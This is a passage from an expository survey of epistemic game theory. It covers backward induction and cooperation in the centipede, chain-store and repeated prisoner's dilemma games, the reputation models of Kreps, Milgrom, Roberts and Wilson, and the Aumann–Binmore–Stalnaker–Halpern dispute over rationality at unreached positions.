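No other strategies can be eliminated. Stopping at move 1 is Ann's best strategy if Bob stops at move 2, and stopping at move 3 is best if he waits until move 4. Bob's two remaining strategies both give him 1 if Ann stops at once, so neither is strictly better in every case.

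The game can therefore end with a stop at move 1, 2 or 3, but it cannot reach move 4. To pass at move 3, Ann would have to doubt that Bob will stop at move 4, but at the start she is certain that he is rational. She could lose that certainty only if he surprised her by passing at move 2. But if she had been certain that he would stop there, she would not have passed at move 1.

Cooperation remains possible in a longer game. In a 100-move game with the same pattern of payoffs, the deletions remove only the last two endings, a stop at move 100 and passing throughout. The players may therefore pass 98 times before Ann stops at move 99, which gives her 100 and Bob 99. But in a game with only two moves, Ben-Porath finds that backward induction gives the only possible outcome. The second player has no later move to predict, so no surprise can change what is best for her, and the first player is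 certain of what she will do.

The single weak deletion reflects the requirement that a player choose well at every position, including those she is certain the game will not reach. Ben-Porath proves that a strategy meets this requirement, for some set of beliefs, exactly when it is not weakly dominated, apart from differences at positions that the strategy itself rules out. Without this requirement, common certainty would exclude nothing in the four-move game. Suppose Ann and Bob had to commit to their strategies before play, perhaps by programming machines to move for them. Bob might commit to always passing because he is certain that Ann will stop at once, so he loses nothing by it. Ann might commit to always passing because she expects Bob to do the same.

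A second round of weak deletion would restore backward induction. Once Ann's plan to always pass is deleted, passing at move 2 never gains Bob anything, and it loses him 1 if she stops at move 3. If that were deleted too, Ann would get 1 by passing at move 1, so she would stop. But this second deletion assumes that Bob, after seeing Ann pass, still considers only the strategies that a rational Ann might use. In the model he can consider others.

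The economists Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg had found the same set of outcomes by giving each player a small doubt about the other's payoffs. Ben-Porath assumes the payoffs are common knowledge, so his players start the game without this doubt.

He concludes that fighting in Selten's chain-store game is also consistent with common certainty of rationality at the start. Suppose every competitor is certain that the store will never fight. The first one enters and the store fights. If this surprises the others into expecting it to fight every time, they all stay out, because staying out gives each of them 1 and being fought gives 0. A store that foresees this earns nothing in the first town and 5 in each of the other 19, for a total of 95, compared with 40 if it never fought.

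### Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Ben-Porath's theorem does not cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the players choose at the same time in each round. *Epistemic game theory* defines initial common belief in rationality for such games too. A rational player's plan must be best at every position that the plan itself does not rule out. As before, each player gets 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

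In a two-round game, both players defect in both rounds. Defecting in round two gives a player a higher payoff whatever she believes, so every rational player defects then. Both players are certain of this at the start, so they are also certain that cooperating in round one cannot bring any reward in round two. A surprise in round one might change a player's opinion of the other, but she would still defect in round two.

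With three rounds, both players may cooperate until the last. Three rational types are enough to show it:

| Type | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Certain at the start that the other is | Certain, if the other's first move is a surprise, that the other is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opener | Cooperates | Repeats the other's first move | Defects | a responder | a tit-for-tat player |
| Responder | Defects | Repeats the other's first move | Defects | a defector | a tit-for-tat player |
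| Defector | Defects | Defects | Defects | a defector | an opener |

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in round one, then copies the other player's previous move. She may therefore cooperate even in the last round, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, so she is irrational. None of the three types considers her possible at the start.

In round three all three types defect, which is always best. In the first two rounds their choices are best for the following reasons.

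**The opener** expects a responder, who will defect in round one and cooperate in round two only if she cooperated in round one. If she cooperates first and then defects twice, she expects 0 + 5 + 1 = 6. If she cooperates twice before defecting, she expects 0 + 3 + 1 = 4, and if she defects from the start, she expects 3. So she cooperates first. If the other player defects in round one as expected, she defects in round two. If the other player cooperates, she concludes that she has met a tit-for-tat player. She then cooperates again, because cooperating in round two and defecting in round three would give her 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting in both would give her 5 + 1 = 6.

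**The responder** expects the other player to defect in every round. Defecting three times would give her 3, while cooperating in round one would give her at most 2, so she defects in round one. If the other player unexpectedly cooperates in that round, she concludes that she has met a tit-for-tat player, who will answer her defection by defecting in round two and then copy her round-two move in round three. Cooperating in round two and defecting in round three would give her 0 + 5 = 5, while defecting in both would give her 2, so she cooperates in round two.

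**The defector** also expects constant defection and does best by defecting in every round. If the other player cooperates in round one, she concludes that he is an opener, who will defect in round two in response to her defection and again in round three. Defecting in both remaining rounds gives her 2, while cooperating in round two would give her only 1.

When two openers meet, each is certain that the other is a responder. A responder is certain that she faces a defector, and a defector is certain that she faces another defector. All of these types are rational, so there is common certainty of rationality at the start. Both players cooperate in round one and are surprised. Each takes the other for a tit-for-tat player and cooperates in round two. In round three both defect, and each finishes with 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, compared with 3 if both had defected throughout.

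Cooperation requires the third round because the surprise must come while two rounds remain, so that a new belief about the last round can give a player a reason to cooperate in the round before it. The beliefs in the example are contrived, and nobody would predict them, but their possibility shows that common certainty of rationality does not force the players to defect from the start.

### Ruling out the errors

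In every example of cooperation so far, somebody has started out certain of something false. B4 gave no probability to the Ann he was actually facing, and neither opener thought that the other might be an opener. Ben-Porath's second theorem concerns what happens without such errors. In addition to common certainty of rationality, it assumes common certainty, at the start, of two further conditions:

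- Each player gives some positive probability to the other's actual type.
- The types that each player considers possible are the same as in the actual state, so nobody is mistaken about what another player has ruled out.

The game then follows the path of a Nash equilibrium, and the players have common certainty of this path from the start. Their plans for positions off the path need not form an equilibrium.

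Ben-Porath suggests thinking of the two conditions in terms of evidence. Suppose people rule something out only when they have compelling evidence against it. The first condition then means that nobody has compelling evidence for something false. The second means that everyone can see what compelling evidence the others have.

These conditions are weaker than the usual assumption behind Nash equilibrium that each player knows what the others will do. Ben-Porath notes that in typical games where everyone moves once and at the same time, they exclude no outcomes beyond those that common certainty of rationality already excludes. They matter in sequential games because they limit surprises. If Bob gave Ann's pass even a small probability, he has to update by Bayes' rule when she passes and cannot replace his view of her with a completely new one.

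In the centipede game, only the first condition is needed. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob gives nonzero probability to whatever she is going to do. If she passes, he had thought this possible, so he remains certain that she is rational and that she expects him to stop at move 4. He therefore expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2. Ann can work this out, so she stops at move 1.

A path belongs to a Nash equilibrium if and only if, at each position along it, the player who moves ends up with at least as much as she could guarantee herself from there. A path that ends with Ann stopping at move 3 fails because Bob gets 3 and could have secured 4 at move 2. A path that ends at move 2 fails because Ann gets 1 and could have secured 2 at move 1. The path that ends at move 1 meets the condition.

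Even so, a Nash equilibrium path need not be the one that backward induction selects, and a player's readiness to change his mind can prevent cooperation as well as produce it. Ben-Porath makes the first point with a larger game, but a small one is enough. Ann can end the game with 2 for herself and 1 for Bob, or hand the move to Bob. Bob can end it with 3 for Ann and 2 for himself, or hand the move back. Ann then ends it with either 1 for herself and 0 for Bob, or 0 for herself and 5 for Bob.

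By backward induction, Ann would choose the 1 at her last move, so Bob ends the game before that and Ann gets 3. But suppose Bob is certain that she will take the 2 at the start. If she passed it up, he would think her irrational and hand the move back, hoping for 5. Ann is certain of this and would end up with only 1, so she takes the 2. Both players are rational, and each is right about the other's type. All of Ben-Porath's conditions hold, yet both players do worse than under backward induction. He found a satisfying set of conditions that selects the backward-induction outcome only when he let players make mistakes in carrying out their plans.

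### Permission and advice

A single consistent case in which Ann passes is enough to refute the claim that players who are certain of each other's rationality must stop at move 1. This refutation applies only to certainty, since Aumann's theorems assume knowledge that no move could overturn. A defender of backward induction could rightly object that passing can be consistent with rationality without being what a rational player should do. The theorem gives no reason to expect Ann to pass, and it is a poor guide to how to play.

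Given what an Ann of type A3 believes, passing is her only rational choice. In general, Ann's estimate of how likely Bob is to pass at move 2 determines what she should do. Common certainty of rationality doesn't supply that estimate, because Bob's choice depends on how he interprets her pass.

In *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1992) imagines a book called "Theory of Games" that anyone can consult to find the rational decision, and asks whether it could ever contain strategies other than those of backward induction. For the four-move game, the answer depends on what kind of book it is. Suppose it gives each player one strategy, and both players read both strategies and trust the book. If it told Ann to pass and then stop at move 3, Bob would stop at move 2, and Ann would do better to ignore the advice. The only advice that both could follow without regret has Ann stop at move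 1.

A more permissive book could list every strategy that survives the deletions, together with the beliefs that would justify each one. The entry for Bob's pass would be odd, because it would have to explain that he may pass at move 2 if he had been certain that Ann would stop and, when she didn't, became persuaded that she is probably not following the book. In the case of A3 and B4, however, she is following it exactly.

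## The view that cooperation rests on doubt about the other player's type

Ben-Porath's players cooperate because one of them starts out certain of something false. Economists usually explain cooperation in games with a known end more simply, by assuming that the players are uncertain about each other from the start. If Bob thinks there is a small chance that Ann is committed to cooperating, a selfish Ann can profit from his doubt by acting as a committed player would.

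A player's type in these models is something only she knows, such as her payoffs or a fixed way of playing. A selfish player has the ordinary payoffs of the game and maximises them. The solution is a sequential equilibrium, as defined by Kreps and Wilson. As in Ben-Porath's model, plans must be best at every position and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Players must also anticipate each other's plans correctly, which common certainty of rationality does not guarantee.

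### The four-move game with a committed passer

Let *q* now be the probability that Ann is committed to passing at both of her moves. Otherwise she is selfish. Both players know *q* and know that Bob is selfish, but only Ann knows her own type.

As before, Bob stops at move 4 and a selfish Ann stops at move 3. Let *p* be Bob's belief, after Ann's first pass, that she is committed. At move 2, passing is worth 3 + 3*p* to him and stopping is worth 4, so the threshold for passing is again *p* = 1/3, where he is indifferent.

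If *q* is above 1/3, a selfish Ann passes at move 1. Both types pass, so Bob's belief stays at *q* and he passes too. Ann then stops at move 3 and collects 4 instead of 2.

If *q* is below 1/3, a selfish Ann can neither always stop nor always pass at move 1:

- If she always stopped, a pass would prove that Ann was committed, and Bob would answer it by passing. A selfish Ann could then pass and get 4.
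- If she always passed, a pass would tell Bob nothing. His belief would stay at *q*, he would stop, and she would get 1 when she could have had 2.

So she must pass some of the time, and she will do that only if passing and stopping are worth the same to her. If Bob passes with probability *b*, passing at move 1 is worth 4*b* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 3*b* to her. Stopping is worth 2, so *b* must be 1/3. Bob will pass a third of the time only if he is also indifferent, so his belief after a pass must be 1/3.

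Bayes' rule now determines how often a selfish Ann passes. If she does so with probability *s*, Bob's belief after a pass is

*p* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*).

Setting this equal to 1/3 gives *s* = 2*q*/(1 − *q*).

If *q* = 0.1, then among 1,000 Anns, 100 are committed, and they all pass. Of the 900 selfish ones, two in nine pass, which makes 200. Bob therefore sees 300 passes, 100 of them from committed players, so his belief of 1/3 that a passing Ann is committed is correct. Ann passes 30 percent of the time overall, three times as often as she would if only the committed type passed.

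The game ends at move 1 in 70 percent of cases and at move 2 in 20 percent. Ann stops at move 3 in about 7 percent, and Bob stops at move 4 in the remaining 3 percent or so. A selfish Ann gains nothing on average from Bob's doubt, because she is indifferent between passing and taking 2. Bob averages 1.9, compared with 1 if he had no doubt.

Real players are unlikely to pass with a probability of exactly two ninths, but the model can work without randomisation. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) lets payoffs vary from one player to the next, so each player has a definite best choice and only the others are unsure what it is.

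### What happens as the doubt shrinks

The same calculation works for any positive *q* below 1/3:

| Probability *q* that Ann is committed | A selfish Ann passes | Ann passes overall | Bob's belief after a pass | Bob passes at move 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86% | 90% | 1/3 | 1/3 of the time |
| 0.1 | 22% | 30% | 1/3 | 1/3 of the time |
| 0.01 | 2% | 3% | 1/3 | 1/3 of the time |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1/3 | 1/3 of the time |
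| 0 | never | never | undefined | never, by backward induction |

As *q* falls, Bob's belief after a pass that Ann is committed stays at one third, because selfish passers become rarer at the same rate as committed ones. If one Ann in a thousand is committed, about two selfish Anns in that thousand also pass. Passing becomes less frequent, since its frequency equals 3*q*.

In the last row, where *q* is zero, the formula for Bob's belief becomes 0/0. For any positive *q*, however small, Bob gives a pass some probability and can use Bayes' rule to work out exactly what it signals. But when *q* is zero, a pass is off-path and Bayes' rule doesn't determine his belief, just as it didn't for Ben-Porath's surprised players. His conclusion must then come from a further assumption about how people interpret surprises.

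Behavior under certainty can differ sharply from behavior under a very small doubt. Ann's changes gradually, since she passes less often as *q* falls and stops when it reaches zero. But Bob passes a third of the time for every positive *q* and never when *q* is zero. Milgrom and Roberts found the same break in the chain-store game. As the competitors' doubt about the store approaches zero, so does the probability that the store fights, but the probability that a fight would deter the next competitor does not.

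### Longer games need less doubt

A doubt of one in ten produces only a little cooperation in the four-move game, but much more in a longer game. Adding two moves at the end, with the same pattern of payoffs, gives a six-move game that from move 3 onward is the four-move game with 2 added to every payoff.

Suppose Bob reaches move 2 believing with probability *p* that Ann is committed, where *p* is below 1/3. By the earlier calculation, she passes at move 3 with an overall probability of 3*p*. If she passes, Bob's position is worth 6 to him; if she stops, he gets 3. Passing at move 2 is therefore worth 3 + 9*p* to him, while stopping is worth 4, so he passes if *p* is above 1/9. Each further pair of moves divides this threshold by 3. In an eight-move game it is 1/27, and a one-in-ten chance that Ann is committed is enough for both players to pass with certainty at their first moves.

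In a 100-move game of this kind, one committed Ann in a thousand is enough for both players to pass with certainty through move 86. A player might stop only in the last 14 moves, and this would still be true if the game had 1,000 moves.

### Tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The best-known result of this kind comes from Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. If Ann might be someone who always cooperates, Bob has no reason to cooperate with her, because he would get 5 in every round by defecting. The committed type must reward cooperation and punish defection, so they used the tit-for-tat player from the three-round example. The strategy is simple, and it had recently won a prisoner's dilemma tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

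Suppose Ann is a tit-for-tat player with probability *q* and selfish otherwise, while Bob is certainly selfish. To simplify the arithmetic, subtract 1 from every payoff, so that mutual defection gives each player 0, mutual cooperation gives each 2, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Kreps and colleagues show what any sequential equilibrium must look like, but they do not work out the whole equilibrium because play near the end is very complicated. In the steps below, *n* is the number of rounds left and *p* is Bob's current belief that Ann is a tit-for-tat player.

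1. If Ann ever departs from tit-for-tat, Bob knows that she is selfish, because the committed type has no other way of playing. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and both defect until the end for a payoff of 0.
2. If Bob defected in the previous round, a selfish Ann defects now. Cooperating would reveal her type, and it would also give her less in the current round.
3. If Bob cooperated in the previous round, he can go on cooperating until Ann defects and defect from then on. This earns him 2*n* against a tit-for-tat player and, at worst, −1 against a selfish one. He can therefore expect at least 2*pn* − 1.
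4. If Bob defected in the previous round, he can make peace by cooperating once while Ann defects, which costs him 1. He is then in the position of step 3 with one round fewer, so he can expect at least 2*p*(*n* − 1) − 2.
5. A selfish Ann can also play tit-for-tat. Her total then never falls more than 5 behind Bob's, because she can be the lone cooperator at most once more than he is. His guarantee still holds when she plays this way, so she can expect at least 2*p*(*n* − 1) − 7.
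6. Suppose Bob has just cooperated and a selfish Ann is thinking of defecting. She would get at most 4 now and 0 afterwards. If she cooperates, she gets at least −1 now and, by step 5, at least 2*p*(*n* − 2) − 7 from the remaining rounds. Cooperating is therefore better whenever *n* is greater than 2 + 6/*p*.

With *q* = 0.1, a selfish Ann plays tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. Both types behave identically during this time, so Bob's belief about her stays at 0.1. She cooperates because a single defection would reduce that belief to zero and end cooperation for good.

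Bob is in effect playing against tit-for-tat. If he defects once and then goes back to cooperating, he gets 4 − 1 = 3 over two rounds, instead of the 4 he would get from steady cooperation. If he waits longer before cooperating again, he loses another 2 for each further round. So he loses at least 1 with every defection. But he can secure 2 per round in all but the last 62 rounds by cooperating, and a plan with more than about 125 early defections would give him less than that. Ann answers each of these defections with one of her own. Counting the last 62 rounds, there are therefore at most a little over 300 rounds in which either player defects.

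That number depends on the payoffs and on *q*, but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate nearly all the time. An equilibrium with early defections is worse for the players than one in which they skip those defections and otherwise play the same way. If such worse equilibria are excluded, nobody defects while more than 63 rounds remain.

These bounds are too large to establish anything about the ten-round game. They also grow quickly as the doubt shrinks, with the figure of 63 rising to 603 when *q* = 0.01. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose. In an example where Bob is certain that Ann plays tit-for-tat, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although one would expect it only in the final round. The theorem shows that a small doubt can sustain long cooperation, but it is too imprecise to predict when cooperation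 will break down.

### Doubt about what the other player knows

Bob himself need not have any doubt about Ann's type. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which Bob knows that Ann is selfish, but Ann isn't sure that he knows. She plays tit-for-tat hoping to deceive him, and he pretends to be deceived because he does better that way. Kreps and colleagues then add another layer, in which Ann knows that Bob knows, but he isn't sure that she does, and both cooperate for the same reasons. The pattern continues for any finite number of layers.

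Milgrom and Roberts give an example with a store and two competitors. The store and the first competitor both know that the store loses money by fighting, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The first competitor still stays out, because the store does not know whether the second competitor has this information and would fight the first to keep the second unsure.

These cases are consistent with Aumann's theorem, because a single gap far up the chain is enough to break common knowledge.

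### Reputation in the chain-store game

Kreps and Wilson applied the idea to Selten's chain-store game by supposing that the store might gain from fighting. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor enters only if he thinks the probability of a fight is below 1/2. In the last town, only a store that gains from fighting would fight, so the competitor stays out if he thinks the probability that the store is of this type is above 1/2. With two towns left the threshold is 1/4, with three it is 1/8, and so on.

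If there is one chance in a thousand that the store gains from fighting, at least the first ten of the 20 competitors stay out. The store earns 50 from those ten towns, compared with 40 in the whole game under backward induction. Near the end, when a competitor enters, an ordinary store fights just often enough to raise the next competitor's belief to the threshold. A selfish Ann chooses how often to pass in the same way in the four-move game.

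In Milgrom and Roberts, competitors are unsure whether the store chooses how to respond to each entrant or follows a fixed rule of fighting them all. They also calculate how quickly a store that always fights would become feared. Suppose staying out is worth at least 0.75 to every competitor, on a scale where being fought is worth 0 and entering peacefully is worth 1. If competitors initially put the probability that the store follows the rule at one in a thousand, at most four of them ever enter against a store that always fights. If they put it at one in a billion, at most 14 do, however many towns there are.

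### The choice of type

In all of these models, the theorist chooses which committed type the players have in mind, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Suppose that in the four-move game the committed Ann passes at move 1 but always stops at move 3. Bob then stops at move 2 whichever type he thinks he is facing. A selfish Ann foresees this and stops at move 1. Selfish players therefore don't cooperate, even if Bob is as unsure of Ann's type as before.

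The repeated prisoner's dilemma is just as sensitive to which other type a player might be. A tit-for-tat player's choice depends on what happened in the round before, so she can't be described just by changing her payoffs in each round. Kreps and colleagues therefore also considered a player who enjoys cooperating when the other does too, and whose total payoff is the sum of her payoffs from each round. If only Ann might be like this, both players defect throughout. Bob defects in the last round whatever he believes, so even an Ann who likes mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn. If both players might be like this, long cooperation is possible, but so is constant defection, depending on what each expects of the other.

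Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a general result about this sensitivity in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Call a pair of average payoffs individually rational if each player gets more than the other could hold her down to. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, this means more than 1 per round for each player. If the committed type is chosen suitably, any such pair can arise, at least approximately, in a sequential equilibrium of a long enough game, even when the probability of that type is arbitrarily small.

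For example, suppose the players alternate between rounds in which both cooperate and rounds in which Ann defects while Bob cooperates. Ann averages 4 per round and Bob 1.5. Suppose also that each player has a small probability of being committed to following this pattern until either player departs from it, and then defecting for the rest of the game.

A selfish Bob will accept this pattern. If he departs from it, he gains at most a few points immediately and then gets 1 per round until the end. If he keeps to it, he may get 1.5 per round instead, since Ann may be committed. If each player gives the other a one-in-ten chance of being committed, 100 remaining rounds are enough to keep him to the pattern. The same amount of doubt as in the tit-for-tat example can therefore support a very lopsided arrangement.

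These models also contain positions that Bayes' rule does not cover. Early in the game both types follow the pattern, so a departure from it has probability zero. Fudenberg and Maskin call such a departure an "impossible" event and assume that everyone then believes the player who departed is selfish. Kreps and Wilson had to make similar choices. In one of their chain-store equilibria, a fight convinces the next competitor that the store is less likely to enjoy fighting. Bayes' rule permits this, but they exclude it as implausible. Adding a committed type therefore determines what players infer from some unexpected moves, but not from all of them.

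Kreps and Wilson already suspected in 1982 that a theorist could get any result by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and they admitted that "nothing in the theory of games" would help with the choice. This seriously weakens the claim that some small doubt or other explains cooperation, because some small doubt would explain almost anything. The problem is less serious if the theorist specifies which type the other player might be and can defend that choice.

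Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an equilibrium by the type needed to support it. Tit-for-tat does well by that standard because it is easy to describe and people plausibly do return favours and retaliate. But hardly anyone would suspect a stranger of being committed to the lopsided pattern.

Milgrom and Roberts propose a more formal test, which counts a theory about the other player as robust if the behaviour it leads to does not refute it. Tit-for-tat passes for most of a long game, since a selfish Ann imitates it until near the end. But the test seems too weak on its own, because two players who follow the lopsided pattern also see nothing that refutes their theory.

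Another reply is to explain where the doubt comes from. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman puts rational players into an evolutionary model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so that the uncertainty about tit-for-tat types follows from the model rather than being assumed. Whether enough people behave like tit-for-tat players to justify the doubt is also an empirical question. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues in the laboratory.

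## What it means to say what a player would do at a position she will not reach

Aumann and Ben-Porath both assume that the players have no doubts about each other at the start of the game. But by Aumann's theorems Ann must stop at move 1, and by Ben-Porath's she may pass. Both proofs are correct. Asheim's *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction* (1999) points to two differences in their assumptions. Aumann's players have knowledge, while Ben-Porath's have only certainty. Aumann and Ben-Porath also mean different things by "rational", which matters at positions the players do not expect to reach.

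### Knowledge, certainty and the beliefs used to judge a plan

In the example where A3 and B4 cooperate, Bob starts out certain that Ann will stop at move 1, and he is wrong. This cannot happen in Aumann's model, because if Bob knows at the start that Ann will stop, she stops.

The other difference concerns whether B4's plan to pass at move 2 is rational. At the start he is certain that Ann is A1, who would stop at move 3 as well as at move 1. If he keeps this view of move 3 while supposing she passes at move 1, he expects 3 from passing and 4 from stopping, so his plan is irrational. But if Ann really passed, he would become certain that she is A0, who passes again, and he would expect 6 from waiting until move 4. B4 is therefore irrational under Aumann's 1995 definition, which uses Bob's initial view of Ann's later choices, but rational under Ben-Porath's, which uses the view Bob would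 hold on reaching move 2.

Samet (2013), in *Common belief of rationality in games of perfect information*, separated the two differences by changing Aumann's definitions to use belief instead of knowledge. The 1995 theorem still holds after this change, so common belief in substantive rationality implies backward induction. Bob believes at the start that Ann would stop at move 3, and the definition keeps that belief fixed even though a surprise might make him drop it.

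Aumann's 1998 theorem, which assumes only material rationality, can fail when it is stated in terms of belief, as the case of A3 and B4 shows. Bob starts out certain that play will not reach move 2, so any choice he makes there passes a test based on his initial beliefs. Ann expects him to pass, so she passes too. Samet finds that the theorem holds if the players' beliefs are interpersonally consistent. Those of A3 and B4 are not, since Ann is certain of something that Bob is certain is false.

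The 1998 proof therefore depends on the difference between knowledge and certainty. The 1995 proof depends on supposing that Ann has surprised Bob while keeping his expectations about later play fixed, and most of the dispute has been about whether this is justified.

### Binmore's objection and Aumann's answer

Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, restated the objection he first made in 1987. A rational Ann doesn't pass because of what she estimates would happen if she did. But if she passed, she would be behaving irrationally, and Bob would be foolish to ignore this evidence when choosing his reply. A model of a player must therefore allow for irrational as well as rational behaviour, or it cannot describe the comparison Ann has to make.

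Aumann's 1995 theorem was a formal defence of the conclusion that Binmore had questioned. According to Binmore, Aumann granted that the conclusion is counterintuitive in some games, but thought it troubles people because they underestimate how strong his assumptions are. Aumann also insisted that his theorem implies nothing about what the players would do if play left the backward-induction path. Binmore thought this limitation undermined the theorem, because we can't judge whether Ann is wise to stop without knowing what would happen if she passed.

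In 1996 *Games and Economic Behavior* published a note by Binmore and a reply by Aumann. In his 1998 paper, Aumann again called the objection unsound. In his model, Bob's plan for move 2 is a fact about the actual state, where common knowledge of rationality holds, and supposing that Ann passes does not change it. He then avoided the dispute for the centipede game by using the proof that considers only positions that play reaches.

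Binmore accepted that Aumann's conclusion follows from his premises but objected to the choice of model. He thought formal methods had added little because the real issues "lie entirely on the surface". Aumann accepted that his way around the dispute does not work for games in general, and that even in the centipede game, the players must still consider what others might do at positions that play never reaches.

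The remaining disagreement is narrower than the exchange suggests. Binmore pointed to a Nash equilibrium of a three-move centipede game, which has a counterpart in the four-move game. Ann stops at move 1, and Bob would pass at move 2 with probability one third, so passing is worth (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2 to Ann, the same as stopping. Binmore argued that common knowledge of rationality at the start gives no reason to reject this equilibrium.

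Aumann's 1998 theorem doesn't rule it out either, since Ann stops and Bob never has to carry out his plan. The 1995 theorem does rule it out, because that theorem requires Bob to plan to stop at move 2. Binmore also thought that Ann could just as rationally pass, since she is indifferent, but both theorems rule that out.

Bob also passes a third of the time in the model where Ann has a small chance of being committed to passing. In the equilibrium Binmore chose, nothing changes suddenly when that chance falls to zero. He saw this as an advantage because game theorists would not then have to claim that their theorems have no bearing on how real people behave.

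### Stalnaker's theorem and Halpern's reconciliation

In 1998 Aumann and Stalnaker took part in a round table on backward induction at a conference on rationality and knowledge. According to Halpern, Aumann stated his 1995 theorem, and Stalnaker then stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction. They appeared to be using the same definitions, and both theorems were correct.

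Substantive rationality concerns what a player would choose if play reached a position, and Stalnaker and Aumann interpret that "if" differently. Stalnaker evaluates the choice using what the player would believe on arriving there. Aumann uses what she knows in the actual state, where play may never reach that position.

To compare the two readings, Halpern built a variant of Stalnaker's model that stays as close as possible to Aumann's. It keeps Aumann's states, strategies and groups of indistinguishable states, and adds a selection function. For each state and each position, this function picks the nearest state in which play reaches that position. If play reaches the position in the actual state, the function picks that state. Otherwise it picks a state in which the players have the same plans from that position onward, although something earlier must be different.

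On Aumann's reading, we test Bob's plan for move 2 by asking whether he knows in the actual state that another choice would be better from move 2 on. On Stalnaker's reading, we ask whether he knows this in the selected state.

A three-move game is enough to separate them. Ann and Bob always receive the same payoff. If Ann stops at move 1, each gets 2. If Bob stops at move 2, each gets 1. If Ann stops at move 3, each gets 0, and if she passes, each gets 3. By backward induction, both players always pass and each gets 3.

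Consider a model with five states:

| State | Ann at move 1 | Bob at move 2 | Ann at move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stops | would stop | would pass |
| 2 | passes | stops | would pass |
| 3 | passes | stops | would stop |
| 4 | passes | passes | passes |
| 5 | passes | passes | stops |

Both players always know which state is actual, except that Bob cannot tell state 2 from state 3. If the actual state is state 1, the nearest state in which play reaches move 2 is state 2, and the nearest in which it reaches move 3 is state 4. The model includes state 5 only because the selection function must also have a value at state 3.

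On Stalnaker's reading, everyone is rational at every position in state 1:

- **Move 1.** Ann knows that Bob would stop at move 2 and leave her with 1, so she takes 2.
- **Move 2.** In state 2, Bob thinks that he might be in state 3, where Ann would stop and give him 0. He doesn't know that passing is better than taking 1, so he may stop.
- **Move 3.** In state 4, Ann passes and gets 3 instead of 0.

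Both players know that the actual state is state 1, so their substantive rationality is common knowledge. Yet Ann stops at move 1, contrary to backward induction, and each gets 2 instead of 3.

On Aumann's reading, Bob's plan is not substantively rational. In state 1 he knows that Ann would pass at move 3, so he knows that passing at move 2 would give him 3 instead of 1. Common knowledge of substantive rationality therefore does not hold, and the example is not a counterexample to Aumann's theorem.

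Bob's doubt in state 2 is understandable. If Ann passed, she would be giving up 2 for what he expected to be 1, so he would wonder whether she would also choose badly at move 3. She would in fact choose well there, but she foresees his doubt and so does not pass.

This example also shows that assuming strict knowledge does not settle the matter. In state 1, Bob knows in the strict sense that Ann would pass at move 3, and nothing that happens in that state can overturn this knowledge. But Ann doesn't pass at move 1 in state 1, and what Bob knows there doesn't limit what he would think in a state where she does pass at move 1.

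### What restores Aumann's result

Halpern's extra condition sets that limit. If a player considers some later play possible in the selected state, she must already have considered it possible in the actual state. Learning that play has reached the position therefore cannot create new doubts about what will happen next. The example violates this condition because in state 2 Bob considers it possible that Ann would stop at move 3, which he had ruled out in state 1.

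If the condition holds, Bob would still know on reaching move 2 that Ann will pass at move 3. Stopping would then be irrational on either reading, so he must plan to pass, and Ann passes at move 1.

The same reasoning works for any game that Aumann's theorem covers. Suppose a player knows, in the actual state, that another strategy would give her more from some position on. That strategy is then better against every continuation she considers possible. By Halpern's condition, she considers no other continuations possible in the selected state, so she also knows there that the strategy is better. A player who is rational on Stalnaker's reading is therefore rational on Aumann's, and the 1995 theorem applies.

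The condition forbids new possibilities, but it allows a player to rule out some that she had considered before. Halpern notes that a condition requiring her beliefs about the others' strategies not to change at all would have to forbid this too, but Aumann's theorem doesn't need that. Ruling out possibilities can only add to what she knows, and the more she knows, the harder it is for her to count as rational under Aumann's weak standard.

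Other restrictions on the selection function seem natural but don't help. Halpern mentions one which says that if a player has not ruled out reaching a position, the selected state should be one she considered possible. The five-state model already satisfies this, since in state 1 Bob knows that play will not reach move 2. The restriction prevents a player from arbitrarily changing her mind about something she had allowed for, but it has no effect at positions she had ruled out.

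Samet published a similar model in 1996, in *Hypothetical knowledge and games with perfect information*. His "hypothesis transformations" map one whole group of indistinguishable states to another, while Halpern's function maps one state to another. Halpern showed in 1999 that selection functions can serve the same purpose. In that paper he also let each player have her own selection function, so that Ann and Bob could disagree about what would have been true. He left this out of the later model because he didn't need it to explain the two theorems.

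In the centipede game, how one interprets the "if" may affect only Bob's plan. If the assumption of Aumann's 1998 theorem also holds, Ann stops at move 1 under any interpretation. But under Stalnaker's interpretation, Bob may still plan to pass at move 2, because he may think that if Ann had passed once, she might pass again.

### The same difference stated in terms of beliefs

Asheim obtained both results in a framework without strict knowledge. His players are cautious, meaning that they take every strategy of the other player into account, even one they consider infinitely less likely than another. Bob might rank Ann's plans by likelihood, with stopping at move 1 infinitely more likely than the rest. If she passes, he rules out that plan and turns to the ones ranked below it.

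Suppose Bob starts out believing that Ann is rational. If stopping at move 1 is her best choice, he must put it at the top of his ranking, but he can rank the two plans that begin with a pass in either order. If he puts "pass twice" above "pass once, then stop", he should pass at move 2. Belief in Ann's rationality at the start of the game, even when it is common to both players, therefore allows Ben-Porath's outcomes.

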